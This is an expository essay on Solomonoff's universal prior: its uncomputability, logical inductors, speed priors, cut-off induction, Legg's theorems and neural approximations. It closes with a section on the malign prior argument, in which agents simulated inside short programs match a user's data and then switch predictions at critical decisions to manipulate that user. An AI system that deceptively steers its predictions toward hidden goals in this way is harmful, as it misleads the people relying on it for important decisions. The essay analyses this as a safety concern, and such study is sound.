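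Another way to remove the shortfall, shown in the last row of the table, is to leave out every program whose output stops. This requires information about a program's whole infinite future. Consider a program that prints a 0 each time it finds another pair of prime numbers that differ by two. Its output is infinite exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs. Neither a long wait for the next 0 nor the arrival of another one shows whether the output will continue forever. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that includes a family of such programs, chosen so that guesses converging to this version of M would also settle, in the limit, which members of the family print forever. No program can settle that for their family, even in the limit. They argue that an ideal of learning should at least be limit computable, since an ordinary machine can't approach anything beyond that level.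 M and its normalisation are limit computable, but this version of M can fail to be.

### A computable process whose limit dominates M

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) studies a different process that also has M's guarantees in the limit. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day while it looks for proofs. The probabilities work like market prices for bets on the sentences. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the price of every sentence converges because otherwise some trader could make unlimited profits from it.

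Garrabrant and colleagues use a logical inductor to predict bits by adding symbols for the bits to the language, choosing symbols that the axioms don't mention. The probability of a string x is the limit of the probabilities the inductor assigns to the sentence stating that the first bits are x. They prove that this limit dominates M. M does not dominate the limit, so for some strings the limit exceeds M by an arbitrarily large factor.

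The limit differs from M because of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A completion of arithmetic is a consistent set of answers to all arithmetical questions, including these sentences. The limit gives the set of completions positive total probability. M can't, because a universal machine fed coin tosses would then print a completion with positive probability, which no machine can do. The limit is therefore not lower semicomputable, although it is limit computable.

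A logical inductor therefore converges to a different distribution from M, one that has no shortfall and predicts at least as well as M in the long run. It also treats unfinished computations more sensibly than dovetailing does. On the toy machine, the dovetailer counts program 111 as printing nothing until it prints, whereas a logical inductor would assign a probability to the sentence that 111 will eventually print something. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of digits of π that are too far out for anyone to compute in time. If no efficient strategy can predict these digits, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each one being a 7, long before it can compute the digit.

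However, the theorems don't bound how long the learning takes. They also allow arbitrarily bad probabilities on any finite number of days. If someone replaced all the probabilities on day 23 with zeros, the process would still be a logical inductor with the same limit.

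## Can any computable function stay close to the universal prior?

Dovetailing gives estimates that converge to M(x) from below, but no program can work out in general how far an estimate still has to rise. A user might therefore settle for a computable function that always stays close to M without equaling it. Such a function exists if the allowed error is a fixed amount, such as 0.001, but not if it is a fixed factor, even a factor of a million.

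### Within a fixed amount

M's values on all strings of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 of those strings (out of 1,048,576 at 20 bits, for instance) have a value of 0.001 or more. For the remaining strings of any length, the computable function can return 0 and be off by less than 0.001.

It also needs good values for the strings on which M is at least 0.001. There may be infinitely many of these, but they form a simple tree. M never rises as a string gets longer, so every initial piece of such a string also qualifies. The tree has at most 1,000 branches at any height, so at most 1,000 branches go on forever. Side branches leave the endless ones at no more than 1,000 places, because none of the strings just after the splits is an initial piece of another, and so their values add up to at most 1. Each side branch contains only finitely many strings.

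Each endless branch is a computable sequence. M decreases along the branch towards a limit of at least 0.001. Once M is below 1.5 times that limit, only one continuation of each length can have a value above three quarters of the limit, since two would add up to more than M's value at that point. A program can find that continuation by dovetailing until its estimate for one continuation exceeds three quarters of the limit.

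The function therefore needs a program for each infinite branch, the limit of M along that branch, and a table of the finitely many strings for which these limits are not accurate enough. One finite program can contain all of this. On the toy machine with four programs, for example, the strings with a value of at least 1/4 are the prefixes of 000... and 0101..., plus 011 if Goldbach's conjecture is false. M stays at 1/2 along 000... from the second bit on, and at 1/4 along 0101... from the third bit on.

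The same reasoning works for any error e above zero, but it doesn't show how to write the program. Nobody can read the branches, limits and table off M's definition. No single program can take e as input and return a correct function for every e, because that would make M computable, which it isn't.

Such a function is also of little use for prediction. Once the data x are long enough that M(x) is below 0.001, the function can return 0 for x, x0 and x1, which makes the predicted probability of a 1 zero divided by zero. A smaller e only delays the problem until M(x) falls below it.

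### Within a fixed factor

Since predictions are ratios, a better requirement is that f(x) always stay between M(x)/c and c·M(x), for some fixed c. The ratio f(xy)/f(x) would then be within a factor of c² of M's prediction. Either bound is easy to meet alone. The constant function 1 is never below M, and since M dominates the fair coin, some fixed fraction of 2^−n is never above M on strings of n bits. But the ratio between these two functions doubles with every bit.

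Leike and Hutter's proof that M is uncomputable deals with the case c = 1, a perfect match. If some program computed M, a second program could use it to print a sequence, choosing at each step the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. Each of these probabilities is at most 1/2, so M's value on the first t bits is at most 2^−t, which shrinks towards zero. But a program prints this sequence, so by dominance M's value on its initial pieces never falls below some positive constant. This is a contradiction, so no program computes M.

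The proof has a small gap if M's probabilities for 0 and 1 are almost equal, because a program that computes them with limited accuracy may be unable to determine which is smaller. Hutter closes this gap by estimating both to within a small ε and choosing the bit with the smaller estimate. Each chosen bit then has probability at most 1/2 + ε, so the product of these probabilities still shrinks to zero.

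The toy machine's computable prior escapes the contradiction because its adversarial sequence starts with a 1, which none of the four programs prints.

If f only matches M to within a factor of c, choosing one bit at a time may not work, because the bit with the smaller f could be the one to which M assigns the higher probability. Looking k bits ahead solves this if 2^k is at least 2c². For c = 10, eight bits are enough, since 2^8 = 256 is more than 200.

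Let x be the sequence so far. It has 2^k extensions by k bits, and M's values on them add up to at most M(x), so at least one has a value of at most M(x)/2^k. On that extension f is at most c·M(x)/2^k. Now let y be the extension with the smallest f, which is no larger than this. M can exceed f by at most another factor of c, so

$$M(xy)\ \le\ c\,f(xy)\ \le\ \frac{c^2\,M(x)}{2^k}\ \le\ \frac{M(x)}{2}$$

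Adding y to the sequence and repeating the procedure at least halves M each time, so M tends to zero. But if f is computable, so is the sequence, and dominance again keeps M above a positive constant. This is a contradiction, so no computable f can stay within any fixed factor of M.

Comparing f's values again needs some care. Hutter shows how to replace a positive computable function with one whose values are exact fractions and differ from the originals by at most a small constant factor. The program approximates a value to within some ε and accepts the approximation if it is more than 2ε. Otherwise it halves ε and tries again. This eventually succeeds because the true value is not zero.

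Hutter also uses blocks to prove a similar result for priors over whole numbers, so the difficulty also arises outside the prediction of bits in order. His n-th block contains 2^(n−1) numbers, and from each block he picks the number to which a given computable prior assigns the least probability. A new prior gives the chosen number in block n the probability 1/(n(n+1)). In block 20, which has 524,288 numbers, the chosen number is at least 1,248 times as probable under the new prior as under the old one, and this factor grows without limit in later blocks.

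### Strings of limited length

The contradiction appears only once the sequence is long enough. The program that prints the adversarial sequence consists of the program for f and a fixed number of extra instructions, so M's value on the sequence can't fall below 2 to the power of minus their combined length. If f has a program of a million bits, M can halve about a million times before the contradiction appears. With blocks of eight bits, a program that stays within a factor of 10 of M on all strings of up to N bits must have at least about N/8 bits.

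A program only slightly longer than N bits can closely approximate M on all strings of up to N bits. It contains one number, the total of M over these strings, rounded down after a little more than N binary places. The program dovetails until its estimates for the strings add up to at least that number. The estimates are never too high, so the error in any one of them is at most the error in their total. M is at least a fixed fraction of 2^−N on each of these strings, so the error is also small relative to each value.

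So for any amount of data a user could collect, some program predicts almost exactly as M does. But the user has no general way to find the number that program contains. Even if the user knew the number, the dovetailer would need a busy beaver number of steps to reach that number.

### Which priors can dominate which classes?

One could give up on M and look for a computable prior that still dominates every computable measure. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) asked, for every pair of seven classes of measures and semimeasures, whether one class contains a prior that dominates everything in the other. He reduced the 49 cases to four, two of which were new. The answer is yes in 15 of the 49. Merging classes that behave alike gives a shorter table.

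| Is there a prior of this kind... | ...that dominates all computable measures? | ...all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | ...all limit computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| computable | no | no | no |
| lower semicomputable | yes (M) | yes (M) | no |
| limit computable | yes | yes | no |

The first row follows from the adversarial sequence. The probability that a computable prior assigns to the initial segments of its own adversarial sequence shrinks to zero as the segments get longer, while the measure that assigns probability 1 to the whole sequence also assigns probability 1 to every initial segment.

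M's shortfall is unavoidable in the second row. If a lower semicomputable prior had no shortfall, the probabilities of all strings of a given length would sum to exactly 1, so lower bounds on the others would give an upper bound on the probability of any one string x. The prior would then be computable, which the first row rules out. Solomonoff's normalisation has no shortfall, but it belongs in the third row.

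The last column concerns sources that no ordinary program can simulate. For these, Hutter gives the machine a halting oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A machine with this oracle can compute every limit computable function to any accuracy, and no others. The adversarial argument also works for such machines, so every limit computable prior fails to dominate some limit computable measure. Hutter notes that between the computable and limit computable classes, there is no largest class that a limit computable prior can dominate. Schmidhuber found a natural class larger than M's that also contains a prior dominating the whole class.

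### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

The adversarial sequence is older than Solomonoff's prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a version of it in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who spent decades trying to develop a logic of induction. Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. He did not think a machine could invent scientific theories, but in a 1966 passage quoted in *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), he still believed that a machine could often calculate how strongly the observations support a given prediction.

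*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) reports that Putnam took Carnap's aim to be the design of a "universal learning machine". Putnam required such a machine to eventually detect every computable pattern in the data and to be computable itself, and he proved that nothing satisfies both conditions. His proof, modelled on Gödel's, was more complicated than necessary. In Sterkenburg's shorter version, we take any computable predictor and always choose a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence has a computable pattern that the predictor never learns.

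This also rules out a third sense of closeness, in which a computable predictor only has to agree with M's predictions in the long run. On the adversarial sequence built against it, the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, while M's probability for that bit approaches 1.

The argument applies to every computable predictor, but printing each bit of the sequence it produces requires computing the predictor's response to all the earlier bits. Generating the sequence therefore takes at least as much computation as making the predictions that fail on it. A computable predictor could still be guaranteed to predict well on sequences from limited classes of programs, such as those that run within a given time.

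### Does Solomonoff's prior escape?

Sterkenburg presents the theory of M as an attempt to satisfy both of Putnam's conditions after all. He distinguishes two senses of "universal." A universally reliable predictor converges to the true probabilities whenever the data's source is computable. A universally optimal predictor does nearly as well as any other possible prediction method on any data, even if the source isn't computable.

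To call a predictor optimal, we need a way to score it. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor loses one point if it gave the actual next bit a probability of 1/2, and two points if it gave it 1/4. Its total loss on x is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to x. If a mixture includes a predictor with weight 2^−100, then by dominance the mixture loses at most 100 points more than that predictor, however long the data are and wherever they come from.

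A mixture of all computable predictors is therefore optimal relative to computable predictors. But by Putnam's argument the mixture isn't computable, so it isn't one of them.

Solomonoff and Levin solve the problem by enlarging the class. Sterkenburg compares this to a standard technique in the theory of computation. Suppose that a program could list, as f₁, f₂ and so on, all the computable functions that give an answer for every number. The function that maps n to fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, so it should be on the list, but it would differ from every function there. If the list may include functions that run forever on some inputs, this contradiction disappears, because fₙ(n) may have no value to add 1 to. Similarly, once the class includes semimeasures, whose machines may stop printing, it contains a member, M, that dominates all the others.

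A program can print rising lower bounds that converge to M's probabilities, but no program can do this for M's predictions, so the predictions are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof of this than Leike and Hutter's. Suppose such a program existed for the predictions. We could then build a sequence by adding 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the 1s continue. At that point we add a 0, then go back to adding 1s until it happens again. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence on which M infinitely often assigns the wrong bit a probability above 1/2, which contradicts Solomonoff's convergence theorem.

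Sterkenburg argues that M's predictions aren't within reach of a computer just because they are limit computable. The user can't wait forever for better approximations and must at some point use the current one. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make these decisions, the user has no practical way to make them either. This is a more general form of nostalgebraist's complaint that a machine never has all the outputs ready when somebody needs to decide. It covers every stopping rule, including one that allows more time for each new bit.

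A defender of M could call it the best available compromise between Putnam's two conditions. Sterkenburg thinks one could equally say that M fails both, and that if both are real requirements, no universal prediction method exists. The theorems are consistent with both descriptions, but they show that only uncomputable priors such as M have its guarantee for all computable sources, so any program a user runs lacks it.

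Solomonoff thought of M as a "gold standard" for real predictors to approximate. Sterkenburg finds this ideal too permissive. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit so that only the program for that predictor finishes in time. Every computable predictor is therefore an approximation to some universal prior. Calling a predictor an approximation is informative only if the machine and the method of approximation are already fixed, and the convergence theorem doesn't single out a machine because it applies to all universal machines alike.

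### Neth's dilemma

The choice of machine leads to a further difficulty, which the philosopher Sven Neth set out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023). Critics of Solomonoff's method have long objected that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. The standard reply is that different universal priors converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. Another long-standing objection is that nobody can compute any of these priors, to which the standard reply is that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that defenders cannot give both replies, because computable approximations don't always converge to each other.

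The predictions of universal priors converge because the priors dominate one another. Sterkenburg notes that any two universal priors still have some sequence on which their predictions don't converge, though each prior, once normalised, gives such sequences a total probability of zero. Computable approximations lack this mutual dominance. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability.

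In a simple example, predictor A treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while predictor B gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to the sequence 000.... After ten zeros, A still gives another zero a probability of 1/2, while B gives it 2049/2050, and the gap widens with more zeros. This disagreement arises on a sequence that has a probability of 1/2 under B from the start. For a suitable machine and time limit, A is an approximation to M, though nobody would seriously propose it as one.

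The dilemma depends on the order in which computing time and data grow. If the data stay fixed and computing time grows, approximations that converge to the same prior's predictions also converge to each other. If we could finish all the computing at every step, the predictions of different machines' priors would also converge as the data grew. But a real predictor must make each prediction after a finite amount of computing, so its data and computing time grow together according to some rule. If that rule is computable, the predictor gives probability zero to its own adversarial sequence, and it is no longer guaranteed to agree with other predictors.

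Neth considers the objection that a defender might claim to hold M itself as a prior and use the approximations only to calculate what it implies. He accepts that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that anyone can do it. A physical agent can apparently represent and act on only computable probabilities, so it is unclear what would make M rather than the approximation the agent's prior.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter discusses the dilemma and does not dispute it. He treats the failure to converge as a consequence of the more basic fact that every computable approximation loses M's guarantee of learning all computable sources. He adds that the theory gives no way to tell which approximations do better over a shorter period, which is what matters in practice, so he argues that the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

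Allowing only approximations that dominate one another would restore convergence. They would then all give probability zero to the same sequences, and by Putnam's argument some of those sequences are computable. The users would agree in the long run, but only because they had all ruled out certain computable patterns before seeing any data. In Neth's view, this defeats the purpose of Solomonoff's prior, which was to assume nothing about the source except that it is computable.

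## How well do computable substitutes predict?

No program can have M's guarantee for all computable sources, but one can have the same kind of guarantee for a smaller class. The simplest way to shrink the class is to limit both the length and the running time of its programs. A commenter under the 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested replacing Solomonoff's method with cut-off induction, which gives equal weight to every program of N bits and runs each for at most T steps.

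### Equal weight on every program of N bits

Suppose each program reads the data bit by bit and outputs a probability for the next bit. If it hasn't answered after T steps, we count its prediction as 1/2. The cut-off predictor multiplies the probabilities each program gave to the actual bits, then averages these products over all 2^N programs. Since every program either answers within T steps or is assigned 1/2, the average is computable and has no shortfall.

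Some programs need fewer than N bits. If a program of k bits marks its own end, the machine ignores whatever follows, so all 2^(N−k) strings of N bits that begin with it behave in the same way. Write ν(x) for the probability this program assigns to the data x, and ξ(x) for the average. The padded copies alone give

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-N}\cdot 2^{N-k}\,\nu(x)\ =\ 2^{-k}\,\nu(x)$$

Equal weights on long strings therefore favour short programs, just as M does. Taking logarithms shows that the cut-off predictor's total log loss exceeds the k-bit program's by at most k bits. This is the dominance argument again, so the bound holds for any data.

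With N = 30, there are 2^30 programs, or about a billion. However long the data get, the predictor loses at most 30 points more than the best of them, and at most 20 more than any program that needs only 20 bits. Each prediction takes up to 2^30 × T steps. If T is a million, a computer that takes 10^18 steps a second needs about a millisecond per prediction. With N = 100, the same computer would need about 40 billion years.

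The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. The predictor might give a probability of 1/2 to each of 30 bits that the best program predicted with certainty, or it might give a probability of one in a billion to a single such bit.

The adversarial sequence for this predictor is outside the class, because printing one bit of it normally requires running all 2^30 programs, which takes far more than T steps.

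Another commenter objected that a time limit usually rules out our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it would take an enormous amount of computing. The proposer replied that scientists rarely simulate anything from the laws of physics up, and that most science outside particle physics looks for approximations that need less computing. A tide table, for example, predicts tides without tracking water molecules. The reply is fair as far as prediction goes, but it means the method is only as good as the best short, fast program. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, so for most real data the best program in that class will predict poorly, and the method may do no better.

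The choice of machine also matters more than it does for M, because translating a program for a different machine adds a header and slows the program down, and either change can push it over a limit. The proposer claimed only that the choice of machine makes roughly no difference.

The proposer later said the idea already existed as AIXI-tl, but a reply in the same discussion corrected this. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses actions using a universal prior, and AIXI-tl is a version with limits on time and length. AIXI-tl searches for proofs that justify a policy, whereas cut-off induction runs every program and averages the predictions. According to the reply, cut-off induction is closer to Schmidhuber's speed prior.

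### A price on running time

A fixed limit of T steps treats a program that needs all T steps the same as one that needs ten, and gives no weight to one that needs slightly more than T. A speed prior instead gives slower programs less weight. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist gives a practical reason to want a speed prior. A user who has to drop some programs to save time will mostly drop slow ones, which already have little weight.

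Schmidhuber based his speed prior of 2002 on the phases of his scheduling algorithm FAST. In the notation of Filan and colleagues, it is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. A program p that takes t steps to print x first does so in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up, where |p| is the program's length. If t doubles, the program first prints x one phase later, and its contribution halves. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, each program contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t. The exponent has a factor of 2 because a longer program first prints x in a later phase and also has a smaller weight in the inner sum.

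They also propose a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p,x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution, just as adding one bit to its length does.

On the toy machine with four programs, suppose the data so far are 01. Program 10 continues with a 0, and program 110, which runs for a million silent steps, continues with a 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, M makes the 0 twice as probable as the 1. If program 10 needs ten steps to print 010, the variant makes the 0 about 200,000 times as probable. Program 111, which searches for a counterexample, has little effect on the variant's prediction. Even if the conjecture is false, a search of 10^100 steps would leave the program with a contribution below 10^−100.

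Speed priors are computable, unlike M, because the longer a program runs without printing anything, the less it can still contribute. This gives the user an upper bound as well as a lower one. After k phases of FAST, all later phases together can add at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's prior.

### What speed priors guarantee

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data exactly and needs n² steps for the first n bits. The contribution of this one program limits each prior's total log loss:

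| Bits of data | M | Variant S_Kt | Schmidhuber's S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| one thousand | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| one million | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| one billion | 100 | 160 | 260 |

Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints a sequence in polynomial time (within a fixed power of n steps), both speed priors make at most on the order of log n errors when guessing each bit. This limit keeps growing with n because the program's running time does.

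For sources that involve chance, only the variant has a useful guarantee. The source must have probabilities that a program can compute, at least to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss over n bits of a predictor that knows the source, with a loss between 0 and 1 for each bit. The expected loss of a predictor that uses the variant exceeds L by at most

$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

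D_n grows no faster than the logarithm of n, though the constants depend on the source. For M, the corresponding quantity stays below a constant. If D_n were 100 after a million bits and the informed predictor had guessed wrong 250,000 times, the variant would make at most 10,200 more wrong guesses than the informed predictor, or about one extra wrong guess per hundred bits.

The proof fails for Schmidhuber's own prior because that prior counts a program's length twice. A program that turns coin tosses into data must read about as many tosses as there are bits of randomness in the data, and these tosses count as part of its length. A fair coin gives any particular string of n bits a probability of 2^−n, but the corresponding contribution to Schmidhuber's prior is only about 2^−2n. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee does not hold for his prior but leave the question open.

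The variant predicts better but is much harder to compute. On n bits of data, Schmidhuber's prior may be as small as about 2^−2n, so roughly 2n phases are enough to make the remaining error small by comparison. Each phase is twice as long as the last, so the computing time is exponential in n. For the variant, very long programs that run quickly still matter, and the error left after k phases is bounded only by about 2/k. The method may need around 2^n phases, which makes its running time doubly exponential. Leaving out smaller factors, 20 bits of data would take about 2^40 steps (a trillion) with Schmidhuber's prior and 2^1,048,576 with the variant.

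Both priors take less time to compute on data from a fast deterministic program, because they assign such data higher values and so need fewer phases. Schmidhuber's prior then takes only polynomial time, and the variant takes exponential time.

A faster method might exist, but neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all data. The proof applies Putnam's argument to sequences that can be printed in polynomial time, instead of to all computable sequences. If a prior could be computed in polynomial time, a program could also print, in polynomial time, the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the prior's prediction. The prior would have to predict that sequence with only logarithmically many errors, but it gets every bit wrong.

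One advantage of speed priors over cut-off induction is that the user doesn't have to choose a limit beforehand. Filan and colleagues compare the speed prior variant, which covers every polynomial, with an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but someone must first choose the polynomial that limits the sources' running time, and the predictor may fail on slower sources.

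### General predictors are long programs

The cut-off predictor is a short program, since it only has to contain N, T and the instructions for averaging. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can learn every sequence that a program of up to N bits can print with no time limit.

His predictors guess each bit instead of giving it a probability, and they learn a sequence if they eventually stop making errors. He allows them unlimited time, memory and data. For any such predictor, there is an adversarial sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program for this sequence needs to be only c bits longer than the predictor, where c is a constant. The predictor gets every bit of the sequence wrong, so it never learns it. If the predictor learns every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, the adversarial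 sequence must need a program of more than n bits, so the predictor must be more than n − c bits long.

Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, the predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if it starts with a million random bits. But it can't learn every sequence up to even a moderate complexity.

Predictors of about the required length exist. Legg builds one from a number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After k bits of data, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the data. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever print that much, and the predictor settles on a correct one. For n = 1,000, the predictor is about 1,021 bits long, plus a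 constant. Nobody has a general way to find h, and the same problem applies to the number needed by the programs that closely approximate M on short strings.

Nearly all of this length is needed to handle very slow programs. Legg also gives a predictor of fixed length that learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program prints within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. Given n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one whose output matches the data to predict the next bit. Any faster-growing computable function can replace the 2^n limit. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute, so Legg's theorem seems unlikely to matter for predicting the output of real computers. It does rule out a simple, fully general theory of computable prediction, and Legg concludes that work on very general predictors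 must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Training a network on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind, described in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained neural networks on the outputs. Each network was trained to predict the next symbol of a sample by reducing its log loss. Ideally, a trained network's predictions match the conditional probabilities of the distribution that generated the samples. A network can apply what it learned from one string to similar ones, whereas rejection sampling learns only from samples that match the data exactly.

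The programs were written in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction language the team designed so that every random program would be valid. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and an output of up to 256 symbols, so the target was a cut-off version of the universal prior. The team changed the probabilities of the instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times as common, and proved that such changes leave the unrestricted prior universal under mild conditions. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes for 500,000 rounds, with 128 sequences per round.

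There is no exact standard of comparison for the universal machine's data, so the team used an upper bound on the loss, calculated from shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a loss below this bound, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. The networks never saw the programs, which makes the result more impressive, but the team describes the bound as rather loose.

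In a second test, the team trained networks on sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting gives the best possible Bayesian predictions for these sources, so the test had an exact standard. The largest Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) matched the algorithm, and the largest LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time, came close.

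Transformers trained on BrainPhoque outputs became slightly more accurate on 15 unrelated algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols predicted poorly on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs did better. This limits the Transformers as substitutes for M, because M's guarantee is about what happens as the data grow.

Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. They also note that if an approximation to M is slightly off at each step, the errors accumulate and add to the constant in Solomonoff's error bound. An error of 0.001 at every step would add 1,000 over a million steps and keep growing with more steps, so the bound would no longer be finite.

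They suggest that large language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg lists 2025 papers by Mingard and colleagues, by Young and Witbrock, and by Wilson among those that use Solomonoff's theory to help explain deep learning. His point that every computable predictor approximates some universal prior applies here too. The BrainPhoque experiment specified its machine and limits in advance, so others can check how close the networks come, but a language model trained on human text has no such machine specified.

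### Not knowing what is missing

In a footnote to the 2024 discussion, nostalgebraist granted that M provably compares favourably with the best computable predictor. But he argued that a particular computable predictor has no way to determine whether it is the best one, or to correct itself if it isn't. In his view, M adds what such a predictor lacks.

Within its class, a cut-off predictor corrects itself, because programs that predict badly lose weight to those that predict well. His point still holds for everything outside the class. Mathematical proof can't remove this limitation in general either. Legg showed that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold beyond which it can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. But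 a predictor that learns all those sequences must be too complex for such a short program to print. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine.

A user may not be able to detect the gap from the data either. Suppose a cut-off predictor with N = 30 receives its own adversarial sequence, which a 500-bit program generates. After a million bits, the predictor has lost at least a million points. By its own bound, every program in its class has lost at least 999,970, so none has done noticeably better than a fair coin. M would have lost at most 500. If the data had come from a real coin, the programs in the class would almost certainly have done no better, but M would also have lost about a million points. A user who can run only the programs in the class can't tell these two cases apart. Raising N and T far enough would add a program that predicts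 this sequence well, but the larger predictor has its own adversarial sequence.

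## What is the malign prior argument?

Approximating M makes sense only if M predicts well on the data that matter to the user. According to the malign prior argument, M may predict badly on exactly the data people use for important decisions, because beings inside some short programs would choose what those programs print.

On the toy machine with four programs, programs 10 and 110 both print 01, then program 10 prints a 0 and program 110 prints a 1. Suppose that program 10 is the user's own universe and program 110 is a different universe. The inhabitants of program 110, called simulators, spend its million silent steps working out what the user has seen so far and what they want the user to expect next. Program 10 outweighs program 110 on the toy machine because it is one bit shorter. Defenders of the argument think that on a real universal machine, programs containing simulators may outweigh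 the ordinary ones.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't determine which bits M predicts badly, and one bad prediction at a critical moment could be enough for the simulators.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) goes through Christiano's 2016 argument step by step. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the discussion site LessWrong, lists ten posts about the argument from June 2018 to April 2025. In one of them, David Matolcsi presents it as a special case of a simpler argument.

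### The premises

The argument needs seven premises. Where a premise assumes that the simulators can compute something, the list adds this in brackets.

1. Some short programs contain whole universes. M ignores running time, so a program that states simple laws and runs them for billions of simulated years has the full weight of a short program.
2. In some of these universes, agents with goals evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
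3. Some of these agents notice that a short program could produce their universe, so that events there affect M. They work out which events are likely to determine the program's output. (They can estimate the lengths of the relevant programs.)
4. They want to influence other universes, and they look for users there who rely on M for important decisions. (They can model worlds that contain users of M.)
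5. They make their universe's output match the data that such a user has seen. (They can compute those data, for example by simulating the user's world.)
6. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they switch to a continuation that serves their goals. (They can predict how the user will respond.)
7. On the user's data, the programs in which all this happens have at least a comparable total weight to the programs that produce the data in the ordinary way.

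Both versions explicitly describe the search for users in premise 4. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano, who describes the first step as gaining "control over the parts of the universal prior that are being used" for important decisions. Xu recommends that simulators look for users whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' own universe a very short program.

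Premise 3 depends on the fact that a program that simulates a universe also needs an output rule, which picks out some events in the universe and turns them into bits. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could put iron on the Moon and remove it would control what this program prints. The rule is long, so the program has very little weight, and simulators would look for shorter rules.

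Xu also considers Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Simulators in such a world might concentrate on the region around the starting pattern, because a rule that reads a cell there is shorter than one that locates a distant cell. They could also use many places at once.

One objection is that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then deviates should be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe and an output rule. The deviation isn't written into it, because the universe's inhabitants decide to deviate for reasons of their own.

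Another objection is that simulators with opposing goals would cancel each other out. But a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so one simple universe may outweigh all its rivals. Xu suggests that even if a hundred universes had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the gains on average. Christiano expects rival simulators to make deals instead of wasting resources competing.

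### Why a roundabout program can be the shortest

Premise 7 depends on program lengths. An ordinary program for the user's data needs the laws of the user's universe, its starting conditions, and a pointer to the user's sensor, such as a camera. The pointer specifies where and when to start reading and how to turn what is there into bits. A program with simulators needs the laws and starting conditions of their universe and a pointer to the output they have chosen to control.

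To explain how a detour through another universe could save bits, Xu describes an inconvenient version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. For almost any task, the shortest program in the inconvenient language is therefore exec, typed the long way, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the inconvenient language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

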